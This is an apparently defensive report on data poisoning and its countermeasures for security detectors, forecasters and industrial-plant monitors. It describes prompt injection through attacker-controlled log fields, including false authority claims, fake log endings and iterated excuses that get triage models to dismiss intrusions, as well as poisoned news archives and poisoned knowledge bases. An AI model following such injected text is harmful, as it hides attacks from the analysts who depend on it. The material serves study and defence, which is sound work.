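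An assessor should therefore measure how often false articles reverse the forecasts, as well as how accurate the forecasts are. She can use past questions and an archive that stops at the forecast date. For each question, she runs the system twice on the unaltered archive, once with a neutral article added, once with a false article meant to raise the forecast, and once with a false article meant to lower it. She records whether the search found the added article and whether the forecast crossed the level at which the agency would act. Because the outcomes are known, she can also calculate the harm separately for the articles that pointed away from the actual outcome.

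### What the defences stop and what they cost

Zhang and Stadie tested two defences that need no retraining. In passage filtering, the model classifies each retrieved passage separately, and the system drops any classified as fabricated. Partitioned retrieval splits the archive into eight parts, runs the forecaster once on each part and takes the median forecast. Each article is in only one part, so it can alter only one of the eight forecasts.

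Both defences reduced the basic attack's success to near the rate expected by chance. Filtering cut reversals from 74% to 23%, and partitioning cut them from 82% to 14%. Both were also easy to bypass. Several differently written versions of a story can defeat partitioning by landing in different parts of the archive and changing most of the eight forecasts. A genuine article with a small false alteration often passes the filter, which removed only 35% of such articles but 99.7% of invented ones. The altered articles were less persuasive, however, and reversed 32% of opposing forecasts.

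The researchers then applied the filter inside each of the eight parts. The table gives the share of opposing forecasts that reversed. When they repeated the forecasts with no attack and no defence, 9% reversed.

| False articles in the archive | Partitioning alone | Partitioning and filtering |
|---|---|---|
| One invented article | 15% | 11% |
| Four invented articles | 38% | 11% |
| Four altered genuine articles | 17% | 7% |
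| Sixteen altered genuine articles | 26% | 18% |

The combination stopped attacks with up to four articles but failed against sixteen, judged by a rule that Zhang and Stadie had set beforehand. The sixteen-article test covered only 42 questions, and the difference between its result and the 9% could be due to chance. But the trend favours the attacker, and a network such as Pravda could publish far more than sixteen articles.

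The combined defence has large drawbacks even when nobody attacks. It changed 29% of decisions on unpoisoned archives, compared with 9% when the researchers reran the undefended system. It discarded 39% of the genuine passages it retrieved, and it needed 48 calls to a language model, while a simple forecaster needs one. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%.

A changed decision isn't necessarily worse, and the researchers claim no difference in accuracy. The loss of genuine news is more worrying for an early-warning office, which needs the first true report of a clash. The model can't distinguish such a report from an invented one. When the researchers tested the filter on genuine articles that were new to the forecaster, it removed 47%.

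Lu and Zhang got better results from a related method, in which they made one forecast from each article separately, added one made with no article, and took the median. This improved the weaker forecaster's Brier score on clean data from 0.250 to 0.222, and a single false article then had almost no effect. Five false articles still flipped 52% of eligible forecasts, because they outnumbered the genuine articles that passed the relevance rating. A list of approved publishers blocked every article from an unknown site without reducing accuracy, but it failed when the false articles carried an approved publisher's name. A filter for text that looks machine-written also failed after a small change in how the model wrote the false articles.

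The approved list failed because it relied on a label that the attacker could write. An agency could prevent this by collecting articles directly from publishers' verified domains, though Zhang and Stadie point out that an attacker can pay to put a press release on a legitimate newswire. They also suggest requiring several independent sources and counting near-identical articles as one, but nobody has measured how much genuine news this would discard. An agency with its own archive can use all of these methods. A system that searches the open web can't be partitioned, so it can use only one of the two defences that Zhang and Stadie tested, the filter.

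### Poisoned knowledge bases for security analysts

Security teams also use language models to triage alerts, or decide which ones an analyst should see. Such a model may look up similar past cases in a knowledge base. The preprint *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that describes each network connection in words, retrieves the five most similar connections from 2,000 labelled records, and asks a small model to classify the new connection. The researchers poisoned the records with copies of attack descriptions labelled as harmless.

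One or two false records made no difference, because the other retrieved records outweighed them. False records equal to 30% of the knowledge base cut the F1 score, averaged over ten kinds of traffic, from 0.270 to 0.167. The proposed defence looks for records whose content doesn't match their label and moves them down the ranking. At 30% poisoning the defended system scored 0.154, slightly worse than with no defence, probably because the reordering also displaced useful records. The detector was weak even before poisoning. Boosted trees scored 0.678 on the same connections without a language model, so these results are limited evidence about a detector that an agency would want to use.

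One false document can mislead a language model when nothing contradicts it. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) planted false write-ups of software flaws among 8,651 real ones and gave them to language-model agents that look for ways to exploit a flaw. This preprint covers vulnerability analysis, not alert triage, but a misled agent could make a similar mistake by dismissing a real flaw as harmless. The agents tended to reject false claims that they could check against the program's own code, but they accepted claims about outside components that they could not inspect. In a comparison of Claude, GPT-5.3 and Gemini with no competing write-ups available, the models adopted the false claim in every tested run. A newer version of Claude rejected some, but not all, of the claims that had misled an older one.

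Park and colleagues' results suggest that an assessor should sort the claims in a knowledge base by whether the agent can check them. Claims about new flaws are the most exposed, because the first public write-up may be the only one for several days.

### Hostile text in logs

An attacker can also influence a triage model without changing its knowledge base. Servers log the web address a visitor requests, the browser name he sends and the username he tries. An attacker controls all three, so he can use them to write messages to the language model that later reads the log. This is evasion, and the same request can carry both the attack and the text meant to hide it.

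Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this on artificial logs with GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old. Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never made it classify an attack as harmless, but false claims of authority did so for 68% of malicious entries. Marking the log fields as untrusted data cut this to 15%, but the rate was 33% in their most restrictive set-up, which also limited the model to a few fixed answers.

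Summaries were more vulnerable than classifications. Text that imitated the end of the log, followed by a reassuring verdict, produced a misleading summary in 96% of cases with no defence and 38% with the most restrictive defence. The misleading summaries usually omitted the attack or played it down rather than explicitly calling the event harmless, so an automatic check for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them.

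Pandey and Bhujang's defences reduced the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 11.8% across all tasks and kinds of text. That average includes one kind of text that never worked and another that hardly ever did. An attacker would use the kind that works best, so the 38% for summaries is a better guide to the remaining risk.

In the single-author preprint *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) studied triage with newer models in a simulated company whose systems follow Google's published designs. The model closed about 90% of the false alarms it received. But even without any hostile text, it also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found (31% to 44%), which removed those attacks from the analysts' queue. An assessor should count these lost attacks even if no adversary is trying to manipulate the model.

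Fixed hostile instructions changed almost nothing in the simulation. Plausible excuses, such as a note that the operations team had approved a debugging tool for an urgent repair, worked better. Canale let an automated attacker revise its excuse after seeing each verdict. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had wrongly closed 19 of 46 cases with no added text. The attacker got it to close 22% of the other 27 on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. With the stronger Gemini 4, the figure was 17%, and three more attempts didn't raise it. Real intruders seldom see the verdict, although they may infer it when nobody responds. Telling a model to treat log text as data doesn't help against these excuses, because they look like ordinary data.

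Limiting what the model may decide worked better than instructing it. In Canale's full system, fixed rules sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close the rest only if it reported high confidence. The detectors found 127 attacks, of which 102 reached an analyst regardless of what the model decided. Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. An automated attacker then tried to hide seven of the attacks that depended on the model's verdict. It failed every time because each attack had set off another alert that the attacker could not influence.

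In three further simulations the model missed four attacks, so the perfect result was partly luck. The simulation also gave the detectors complete logs and a reliable record of which device belonged to whom. On one real set of login records, Canale's pipelines detected hired intruders only once while staying within the limit of ten false alarms a day.

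## Protecting and cleaning the training data

Rules that limit what a model may decide, such as Canale's, contain the damage from a misled model but leave the false examples in its training data. An agency that trains its own model can act earlier by restricting who may write to the data, verifying that nobody has altered it since collection, removing suspect examples before training, and choosing a training method that tolerates a few false examples. Each step has to deal only with the false data that got past the earlier ones.

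### Restricting who can write

Restricting write access is the most direct defence against label flipping by an insider or by someone with a stolen password. The customs agency could let only its eleven analysts change the verdicts on past alarms, and require a second analyst to confirm any change from malicious to harmless. If the analysts make 40 such changes a month and each check takes ten minutes, the checks take less than seven hours a month. The rule fails if two analysts collude or, more probably, if the second one approves changes without looking at them.

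The agency can't keep outsiders out of its traffic records or the sharing platform in the same way. It could take only a few of the platform's recordings from each submitter and wait a month before training on them, so that antivirus companies have time to correct their verdicts. But an attacker can get around the limit by opening more accounts, and the wait leaves the detector a month behind on new attacks.

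The NSA and its partners consider a list of trusted sites insufficient protection for data crawled from the web. They suggest accepting an item only if it appears on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to poison all of them. This would stop someone who buys one expired domain, but it would do much less against a network such as Pravda, which already publishes the same claims on many sites. It would also discard true reports that only one outlet carried.

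### Hashes, signatures and append-only records

A cryptographic hash function can show whether anyone has changed the data since the agency collected them. The function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash, and changing even one byte of the file gives a completely different hash. The agency computes the hash when it collects the data and again before training. If the two hashes differ, the file has changed.

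A hash does not protect against an intruder who can replace both the file and the stored hash, but a digital signature does. The person responsible for the data signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can produce a valid one for an altered file. The NSA and its partners recommend signing the original data, having each person who revises it sign the revision, and using signature methods that would withstand a quantum computer.

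They also recommend keeping an append-only record of changes, where people can add entries but not remove them. In a common design, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks every later link. When the agency corrects an example, it adds the corrected version as a new entry and keeps the old one. Before each training run, the agency checks the database's digital certificate. If the check fails, it stops the run and audits the whole database. The record provides each example's provenance, a verifiable history of where it came from and who changed it.

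These controls work well against an intruder who edits stored data. Hashes also stop split-view poisoning if a dataset's publisher supplies a hash for each item and users discard any download that doesn't match. Computing hashes takes little computing power. The main drawbacks are the staff time spent managing keys and the loss of genuine items that fail the check because of harmless changes, such as a website resizing its pictures.

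Hashes don't help against frontrunning, because the Wikipedia snapshot already contains the false text when its publisher computes the hash. The guidance instead advises publishers to copy pages in a random order, or to freeze edits long enough for someone to review them before the snapshot. Both measures depend on reviewers who can recognise a malicious edit.

A valid signature proves that the data have not changed since someone signed them, but they may already have been false. If a company had collected the doctored printer file and signed it on arrival, the signature would be valid even though the example was poisoned. An administrator who holds the signing key can also sign false data, so the agency should give the key to someone who can't edit the data.

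The NSA and its partners acknowledge this limit for content credentials, signed notes attached to a picture or other file that record its origin and edits. They also advise customers to ask suppliers to formally certify that their datasets and models contain no known compromised data. A supplier could honestly certify this about a model with a backdoor that nobody has found.

### Four ways to remove suspect examples

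False examples that arrive through a legitimate route have valid signatures, so the agency has to look for them in the data itself. Removing suspect examples before training is called sanitisation. The NIST (2025) taxonomy describes several sanitisation methods, which are based on different assumptions about what poisoned examples look like.

The method known as RONI, which Nelson and colleagues introduced for spam filters, assumes that a poisoned example makes the model worse.

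1. Train a model on a small set of trusted examples and measure its accuracy on a separate trusted test set.
2. Add one new example and train the model again.
3. Reject the example if accuracy falls by more than chance would explain.
4. Repeat this for every new example.

Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), which discards training examples that lower a model's accuracy, is well suited to defending against the word-list attack on spam filters, where each message changes thousands of word scores. It is slow, since screening 100,000 examples at one second each takes about 28 hours. It also fails against a backdoor, because a backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary test cases unchanged.

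Training data can be cleaned without labels or trusted data by training models on subsets of it and having them vote on what to remove. Cretu and colleagues developed this method for network packets, according to NIST. An agency could divide a month's traffic by day and train a small anomaly detector on each day. All 30 detectors would then classify every connection, and the agency would discard those that a majority flagged as abnormal before training the final model. An intruder who was active on three days would corrupt only three of the 30 votes. The method fails if he was active every day, because every detector will have learned to treat his traffic as normal.

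Outlier removal relies on poisoned examples lying far from clean ones. The defender represents each example as a point, with one coordinate for each feature, and discards the points farthest from the centre of their class. In more elaborate versions, the defender looks for unusual directions in the data or unusual activity inside a neural network. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that attackers can defeat such filters by placing their poisoned examples close to one another, or by using an optimiser to keep them within the normal range. Rare but genuine examples are also outliers, so the filter may discard the few records an agency has of an unusual attack.

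The newest of the four methods compares each example with a few that an expert has already checked. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, assume that an investigation has confirmed some examples as clean and some as poisoned. For images with ten possible labels, they used just 22 verified examples, made up of two clean ones for each label and two poisoned ones. They trained a neural network on a separate collection of images to place similar images close together, then gave every unverified image a score,

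g = Σ exp(τsⱼ)gⱼ / Σ exp(τsⱼ),

where the sums run over the verified examples, sⱼ is the image's similarity to example j, and gⱼ is 1 if that example is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The number τ controls how much the closest examples dominate. The method discards an image if its score is 0.5 or more.

Suppose τ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the 20 clean examples. If its similarity to both poisoned examples is 0.9, its score is about 0.85 and the method discards it. If that similarity is 0.6, the score is about 0.21 and the method keeps it.

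In every test of targeted attacks on a set of 50,000 images, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images. It discarded 769 to 995 images in all, so between a third and a half of the discarded images were clean. Some of the attacks had worked every time before cleaning, but afterwards they succeeded in at most 5% of trials. In one test, the method from *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* also reduced the attack's success rate to 5%, but it discarded about 20,000 images, compared with about 900 for SAGE. SAGE was less effective against four backdoors, which succeeded at least 90% of the time before cleaning and 13% to 46% of the time afterwards.

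An agency would have difficulty getting the first two poisoned examples. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of clean-label poisons in images. Security staff may have an advantage, since an investigation like McAfee's or Microsoft's leaves them with a collection of known false files. But Han and colleagues tested the method only on images, and not against an attacker who knows about it. They suggest that such an attacker might make his false examples less alike, which would somewhat weaken the attack.

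Deleting every poisoned example would not undo all of the damage. Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, relabelled some of the spam in a training set as legitimate, poisoning between 2% and 11% of the examples. The model's recall fell from 92% to an average of 80%. When they deleted exactly the poisoned examples, recall recovered only to 87%, because the model could no longer learn from the genuine spam that had been deleted. An agency that finds flipped labels should therefore correct them instead of deleting the records.

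### Learning firewall rules from live traffic

A firewall that learns continuously can't wait for an expert to verify its training examples. In *WAPP*, a few malicious requests per thousand were enough to spoil the rules a web firewall learned for what a username field should accept. The paper then adds a trust filter with seven checks, none of which needs clean data to start from.

- It drops requests that the firewall's other rules flagged, and bans a source after three flags.
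- It learns only from requests that the application answered successfully.
- It writes no rule until it has at least 50 requests.
- Those requests must come from at least 50 internet addresses.
- They must be spread over at least 12 hours.
- It can cap the number of requests it learns from any one address.
- It allows a special character, such as a quotation mark or a slash, only if at least 90% of the observed values contain it.

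The researchers tested the filter on 1,080 clean and 116 malicious training requests. Their resilience score combines the first two columns of the table, and higher is better.

| Filter | Learned rules that accept at least one attack | Test attacks let through | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 35% | 53% |
| Older method of profiling web requests | 55% | 29% | 62% |
| All seven checks | 11% | 9% | 90% |

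About a third of the malicious requests remained in the training data even with all seven checks. The filter succeeded mainly because of the check on special characters, which limits what a rule can accept even when the rule is learned from poisoned data. Without that check, resilience fell to 77%. Removing any other single check made no difference, so the others largely duplicated one another.

The same check also blocked many legitimate users. On the username field, the filtered firewall let no attacks through even when 10% of the training requests were malicious, but it rejected 12 of 15 legitimate usernames. In a free-text field, it rejected the comment "Great product, arrived on time!" because too few earlier comments had contained a comma or an exclamation mark.

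In a further test on usernames, the 90% threshold rejected 28 of 43 legitimate names, while a 10% threshold rejected none and still blocked all 13 attacks. However, the lower threshold probably gives up much of the protection against poisoning. When the researchers simulated an attacker who spread his requests over 60 addresses and more than 12 hours, he got his chosen character into as many as half of the observed values, well short of 90% but far above 10%. *WAPP* reports no poisoning test at the 10% threshold, so an agency should run one before relying on that setting.

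### Training that tolerates some poison

Robust training is meant to limit the effect of false examples that get through. The NSA and its partners suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. That should help against random label flips, but not against a backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents.

A trimmed loss makes the model ignore the examples that it fits worst. The developer chooses both the parameters θ and a subset I of n examples to minimise the total error

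Σ L(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ), taken over the examples i in I.

Jagielski and colleagues proposed a defence for models that predict numbers. The computer fits the model to all the data, keeps the n examples with the smallest errors, refits it to those, and repeats until the subset stops changing. To choose n, the developer has to guess how many examples are false, and most of the data must be clean.

Suppose an office estimates the usual monthly deaths in a district from seven reports of 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 30 and 30, of which the last two are false. The plain average is 10.6. Dropping the two reports farthest from it and averaging again gives 2.8, the average of the five genuine reports. If the attacker instead plants two reports of 4, the average is 3.1, and the two farthest reports are the genuine 2s. Dropping those gives 3.6. The subtler attack survives trimming but shifts the estimate by only 0.8, compared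 with the 7.8 that the false 30s would cause without trimming. Trimming is also dangerous for an early-warning office because it would discard the two reports of 30 deaths even if they were genuine.

The other main method, partitioned ensembles, applies to training data the idea that Zhang and Stadie applied to a news archive. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) use a hash of each example to assign it to one of k separate parts, train a model on each part, and let the models vote. An example's part depends only on its own content, so a false example added by an attacker doesn't move any others. It changes only one part, and therefore at most one model and one vote.

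This gives a certified defence, a training method with a proof that a prediction cannot change if at most a stated number of examples are poisoned. Suppose an agency divides 100,000 examples among 250 models. For one connection, 180 models vote malicious and 70 vote harmless. Every vote the attacker turns takes one from the majority and gives one to the minority, so 54 false examples can at worst make the result 126 to 124. A 55th could produce a tie. If the majority has a votes, the minority has b, and ties go to the minority, the number of insertions that cannot change the result is

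(a − b − 1) / 2, rounded down.

In this case, the guarantee covers 54 added or removed examples, or about 0.05% of the training set. It covers only 27 altered examples, because altering an example counts as removing one and adding another, which can affect two parts of the training set. If the attacker can change only labels, the defender can assign examples to parts without using their labels, so that each changed label affects only one vote.

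The agency can use this guarantee even if its data are already poisoned. If the vote is 180 to 70 and the training data include up to 54 inserted examples, the answer would have been the same without them. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection extends to backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. The guarantee holds however cleverly the attacker designs his examples, and even if he knows about the defence.

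The drawback is that each model learns from only 400 examples, which does less harm on simple tasks than on difficult ones. On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of their predictions against more than 500 insertions, nearly 1% of the training set. On small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, they could guarantee half against only nine insertions, or about 0.02%. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partitioning may be close to the best possible defence. If the conjecture is true, partitioning comes within a constant factor of the limit for any defence, provided that the models need as few examples as possible to learn the task. *Run-Off Election* (2023) improves the guarantees by holding a second vote between the two leading classes, but this can't help a detector with only two classes, malicious and harmless.

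A certificate also guarantees only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the agency has 40 genuine records of an unusual kind of attack, at most 40 of the 250 models will have learned from one. The other 210 may well vote "harmless", and that wrong answer would then be certified.

Bena and colleagues tested smaller ensembles, of 3 to 33 models, against flipped labels. On the spam data, dividing the examples by hash raised recall by an average of only 1.4 percentage points over a single model. Their own method, which estimates how suspicious each example is and puts the most suspicious ones in the same part, raised it by 2 points. On a chemistry dataset with only 1,525 training examples, partitioning lowered recall. Even when the researchers specified which examples were poisoned, the ensemble's recall averaged 72%, compared with 79% for a single model trained on all the poisoned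 data.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most published defences lack such a proof and rest on experiments, often against attacks that were not designed to evade them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed three attacks to get past common data filters, including filters that remove examples with unusual neighbours or a high training loss. Poisoning 3% of the training data raised the error rate of a spam filter trained on the Enron emails from 3% to 24%. Trimmed loss also relies on training loss to detect poisoned examples, as one of the defeated data filters did. *Run-Off Election* describes the field as a "cat and mouse" game in which stronger attacks quickly break new defences.

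Standard sanitisation did no better against the stealthiest of the clean-label malware backdoors that Severi and colleagues built. They put 6,000 poisoned files, 1% of the total, into the training data of a boosted-tree classifier and tried three filters. The first groups similar files, the second (spectral signatures) checks for an unusual shared direction in the data, and the third (an isolation forest) checks for files that a few random splits can separate from the rest.

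| Backdoor | Filter | Poisoned files removed | Clean files removed | Malware with the trigger that the classifier still detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | None | 0 | 0 | 56% |
| Conspicuous | Grouping | 3,372 | 93,430 | 71% |
| Conspicuous | Spectral signatures | 961 | 44,999 | 67% |
| Conspicuous | Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 99% |
| Stealthy | None | 0 | 0 | 83% |
| Stealthy | Grouping | 1,607 | 115,282 | 84% |
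| Stealthy | Spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 79% |
| Stealthy | Isolation forest | 204 | 8,927 | 84% |

When the researchers limited the isolation forest to the 32 most important features, it removed every poisoned file in the conspicuous attack. With all the features, it found only about 1% of the poisoned files. None of the filters did much to protect this classifier against the stealthy attack, which copies combinations of values common in harmless software. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) presents a later defence that makes such backdoors less successful, keeps false positives low and does not require a separate set of clean files.

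Defenders can reply that a filter is still useful if it forces the attacker to do more work for a smaller result. In the table, the conspicuous backdoor let 44% of the malware through and the stealthy one only 17%, so avoiding the filters cut the attacker's success by more than half. NIST describes the same trade-off between an attack's success and its stealth. Koh and colleagues found that many earlier attacks, which took no account of defences, failed against the filters they tested. Most recorded attackers used crude methods, so ordinary filters may stop a good share of real attacks.

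Adding more layers helps only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose three filters each miss 30% of poisoned examples. If their errors are independent, only 2.7% get past all three, and an attacker who needs 55 poisoned examples in the training set has to submit about 2,000. But if all three filters flag unusual examples, an attacker who makes poisoned examples look ordinary may get them past all three, and the second and third filters do little except discard more clean data.

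The customs agency would do better to combine controls that depend on different things. If it accepts at most five recordings from each submitter and trains a partitioned ensemble, an attacker needs at least 55 false recordings from 11 accounts to overturn a vote of 180 to 70. The attacker will probably need more, because some recordings will land in the same part of the training data and others will fail to change their model's vote.

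## Telling an attack from ordinary change, and recovering

Some false recordings will get past the customs agency's submission limits and filters, and the detector will learn from them when it is next retrained. Every retraining carries this risk, but the agency still has to retrain because offices install new software and intruders change their tools. A detector trained on last year's traffic misses threats and raises false alarms. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites recordings of one test plant from two periods. Drift between them had made a detector trained on the older data useless.

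### Sudden and gradual change

According to May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners, a slow change in a model's inputs or performance is more likely to be drift, while an abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want a large effect quickly. The sudden floods of false data in the Gmail and VirusTotal cases fit this rule of thumb, though slower attacks might have gone unnoticed.

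Ordinary changes can be abrupt too, as two of the guidance's examples of drift show. In one, a data supplier switches from miles to kilometres, which would raise every recorded distance by 61% overnight. In the other, a merger changes who uses which files, and a detector could mistake the new pattern for an intrusion. An agency that treated every abrupt change as an attack would waste time on such cases, but it would at least investigate them. The other half of the rule, treating slow changes as drift, is more dangerous because an analyst who follows it will probably retrain the model on data that an attacker may have poisoned.

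### Boiling the frog

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) designed an attack that looks like drift. They called it "boiling frog" poisoning, after the folk tale that a frog will stay in water that heats slowly enough.

Their target was a detector for Abilene, a research network that linked 12 sites across the United States. The detector was meant to notice floods of traffic intended to knock a victim offline. It used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of measurements. On Abilene, four patterns were enough to describe most of the traffic. Write x for the traffic on every link at one moment, c for the average traffic and P(x − c) for the part of the difference that the four patterns explain. The detector raises an alarm when the squared length of the remainder,

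‖(x − c) − P(x − c)‖²,

exceeds a set level.

The attacker plans to flood one route through the network. He first adds junk traffic to that route, mostly when it is already busy, so that its traffic varies more. When the operators retrain the detector, variation along that route becomes part of the normal patterns. Less of the later flood then falls outside those patterns, so it may raise no alarm.

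Rubinstein and colleagues first tested a single week of poisoning on real Abilene traffic. They simulated a flood on each of the 144 routes in every five-minute period of the following week. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. It missed 28% after an attacker who could see only his own link had raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%. With the same increase in traffic, an attacker who knew all present and future traffic, which is unrealistic, could make it miss 38%.

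In the boiling-frog test, the operators retrained the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, after deleting anything the current detector had flagged. The attacker began with a little junk traffic and added more each week. When traffic on the affected links grew by 5% a week, the detector missed half of the floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%. Increases of 1% or 2% a week took much longer to have a similar effect.

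Deleting flagged traffic did little to stop the attack. On the three slower schedules, the detector rejected only about 5% of the junk. On the fastest schedule, it rejected much more at first, but after about a month its rejection rate had fallen to the same level because it had learned to accept the junk.

The attacker had to raise traffic by about 18% in a single week to make the detector miss half of the floods. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, describes the slower attack as needing only a 5% average increase spread over three weeks. But if traffic grows by 5% each week, it is nearly 16% higher by the third. If this is what Nelson means, the slower attack saves little traffic, and its main advantage is that no single week looks unusual.

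The multi-week figures come from simulated traffic with no long-term drift. Nelson explains that the real traffic changed so much between weeks that the PCA detector often performed badly even without poisoning. The simulation therefore gave the detector favourable conditions, but the detector still failed. On the real network, the operators could also have attributed every missed flood to ordinary changes in traffic.

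### An alarm that moves

For example, a detector might track a single measurement whose normal readings have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and raise an alarm at three standard deviations above the mean, or 130. An attacker adds 50 readings of 128 to 1,000 normal ones without setting off the alarm. After the detector is retrained on all of them, the mean is 101.3, the standard deviation is 11.4 and the alarm threshold is about 135.6. An intrusion that produces a reading of 135 would have been caught before the retraining but now goes undetected.

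The attacker can repeat the attack at the next retraining, with higher readings. The table assumes each retraining uses 1,000 new normal readings and 50 false ones. After the first round, the false readings sit two points below the current alarm threshold. The last column shows a threshold based on the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the readings from their own median. Multiplying the MAD by about 1.48 makes it match the standard deviation when the readings follow a bell curve.

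| Retraining | False readings | Alarm from mean and standard deviation | Alarm from median and MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | None | 130.0 | 130.0 |
| First | 128.0 | 135.6 | 132.5 |
| Second | 133.6 | 137.9 | 132.5 |
| Third | 135.9 | 138.9 | 132.5 |

An attacker facing the median-based alarm would have to keep his readings below 132.5, but the result would be the same. The median and MAD depend on how many readings are high and hardly at all on how high they are, so he gains nothing by repeating the attack unless he adds more readings.

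The ordinary alarm levels off as well if the attacker's share of the readings stays small. If he supplies a share p of them and always places them just under the alarm, it climbs towards

100 + 30 / √(1 − 10p).

With 50 false readings among 1,050, this limit is about 141. As p approaches 10%, the limit grows without bound, so an attacker who supplies a tenth of the readings can eventually hide an intrusion of any size. With 20% false readings, the median-based alarm would rise only to about 145. That alarm fails completely when half of the readings are false.

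Rubinstein and colleagues' defence, ANTIDOTE, applies the same idea to a whole network. It looks for the patterns with the largest MAD instead of the largest variance and sets its alarm level from the median and MAD of the remainders. In the one-week tests, attackers evaded it about half as often as they evaded the PCA detector. It was slightly worse than PCA at separating floods from normal traffic on unpoisoned data, but better once the junk had raised average traffic by 5%. At increases above 20%, the PCA detector was close to guessing, while ANTIDOTE's performance stayed fairly stable.

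The all-knowing attacker did the least damage to ANTIDOTE, but his junk traffic had been optimised against PCA. An attacker who optimised the traffic against ANTIDOTE might do more damage. Robust alarms also adapt slowly to a genuine change that affects a small share of readings. If the agency starts a nightly backup that produces 50 high readings a week, its analysts will keep receiving false alarms until somebody approves the backup as normal.

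### Detectors in industrial plants

A detector in an industrial plant learns how pumps, valves and tank levels normally change together. Kravchik and colleagues tested an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings and tries to reconstruct them. The detector raises an alarm if the gap between the real and reconstructed readings stays above a threshold for a set period.

Their attacker controls one water-level sensor and wants to report a low level while the tank is full, so that it overflows. The plant's controller and the detector both receive his false readings, and the operators retrain the detector only on data that raised no alarm. He therefore shifts his readings from the normal pattern towards the false one in steps, and takes a smaller step whenever the last one would have caused an alarm. The researchers assumed that he knows everything about the detector, and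 they justify this by arguing that states often sponsor attacks on such plants.

They tried this stepwise method and a more complex optimiser on seven attacks recorded at a small water-treatment plant in Singapore. Each false sample is a series of readings. The table shows how the number of consecutive readings the detector modelled at once affected the results.

| Readings in each stretch | Stepwise attacks that succeeded | Average false samples needed | Optimised attacks that succeeded |
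|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 3 | 6 of 7 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 15 | 5 of 7 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 20 | 4 of 7 |

(The averages cover the six stepwise attacks that succeeded at every length.)

At the detector's usual threshold of 0.2, the two attacks in which the false water level itself changed gradually were the easiest, needing only one or two false samples. At a threshold of 0.1, one of the two failed for every stretch of 10 readings or more. Kravchik and colleagues had no access to the plant, so they reconstructed the attacks from ordinary plant data. They found that they could lower the threshold to 0.05 on this plant without causing false alarms. A plant whose equipment and raw materials change more would probably need a higher threshold.

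Earlier that year, Kravchik and Shabtai had reported in *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) that a detector of this type resisted poisoning for all ten attacks they considered relevant. One failed attempt at poisoning, even by experienced researchers, is therefore weak evidence that a detector can resist it. According to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), researchers have also studied corrupted training data for plant detectors much less than evasion. Studies of continual retraining leave open what happens when the first set of "normal" data is already contaminated.

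### Comparing with something that stays the same

Boiling-frog poisoning works because defenders judge each new model against the one before it. Naveiro's supermarket attacker escaped a monitor in the same way. If an agency investigates only when traffic grows by more than 5% in a week, an attacker who adds 2% a week will never trigger an investigation, but traffic will almost triple in a year. The agency needs to compare against a baseline that its own retraining cannot change.

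One way to tell an attack from ordinary change is to use a fixed test set with trusted labels, like the one used to draw a damage curve. The agency should add new threats to a separate part of the set and report scores for each part.

The agency can also replay recorded attacks through the live system and count how many the detector flags. It must keep these recordings out of the training data, or the detector may learn to recognise the recordings themselves. For example, it might replay 50 variants of the smuggling ring's tool after each retraining.

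| Model from the first of | Recall on the fixed test set | Variants detected, of 50 | Lost since last month | Lost since January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 90.0% | 45 | – | – |
| February | 90.2% | 42 | 3 | 3 |
| March | 89.9% | 38 | 4 | 7 |
| April | 90.1% | 34 | 4 | 11 |
| May | 89.8% | 29 | 5 | 16 |
| June | 89.9% | 24 | 5 | 21 |

The drop from one month to the next is too small to look alarming, and overall recall hardly changes, but the loss is obvious when the current model is compared with January's. The ring can't have caused it by changing its tool, because the 50 recordings stay the same. The detector may be losing its ability to detect old threats as new data replace old data, so the agency should also replay recordings of other tools of the same age. If the detector still catches those, poisoning becomes a much better explanation.

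The agency can also run a frozen older model beside the current one and have analysts review a sample of the connections that the two models classify differently. The most useful ones to review are those that the old model flags and the new one passes. Drift also causes such differences, but if an analyst finds that one of these connections was an intrusion, the change in the model's output is harmful whatever caused it.

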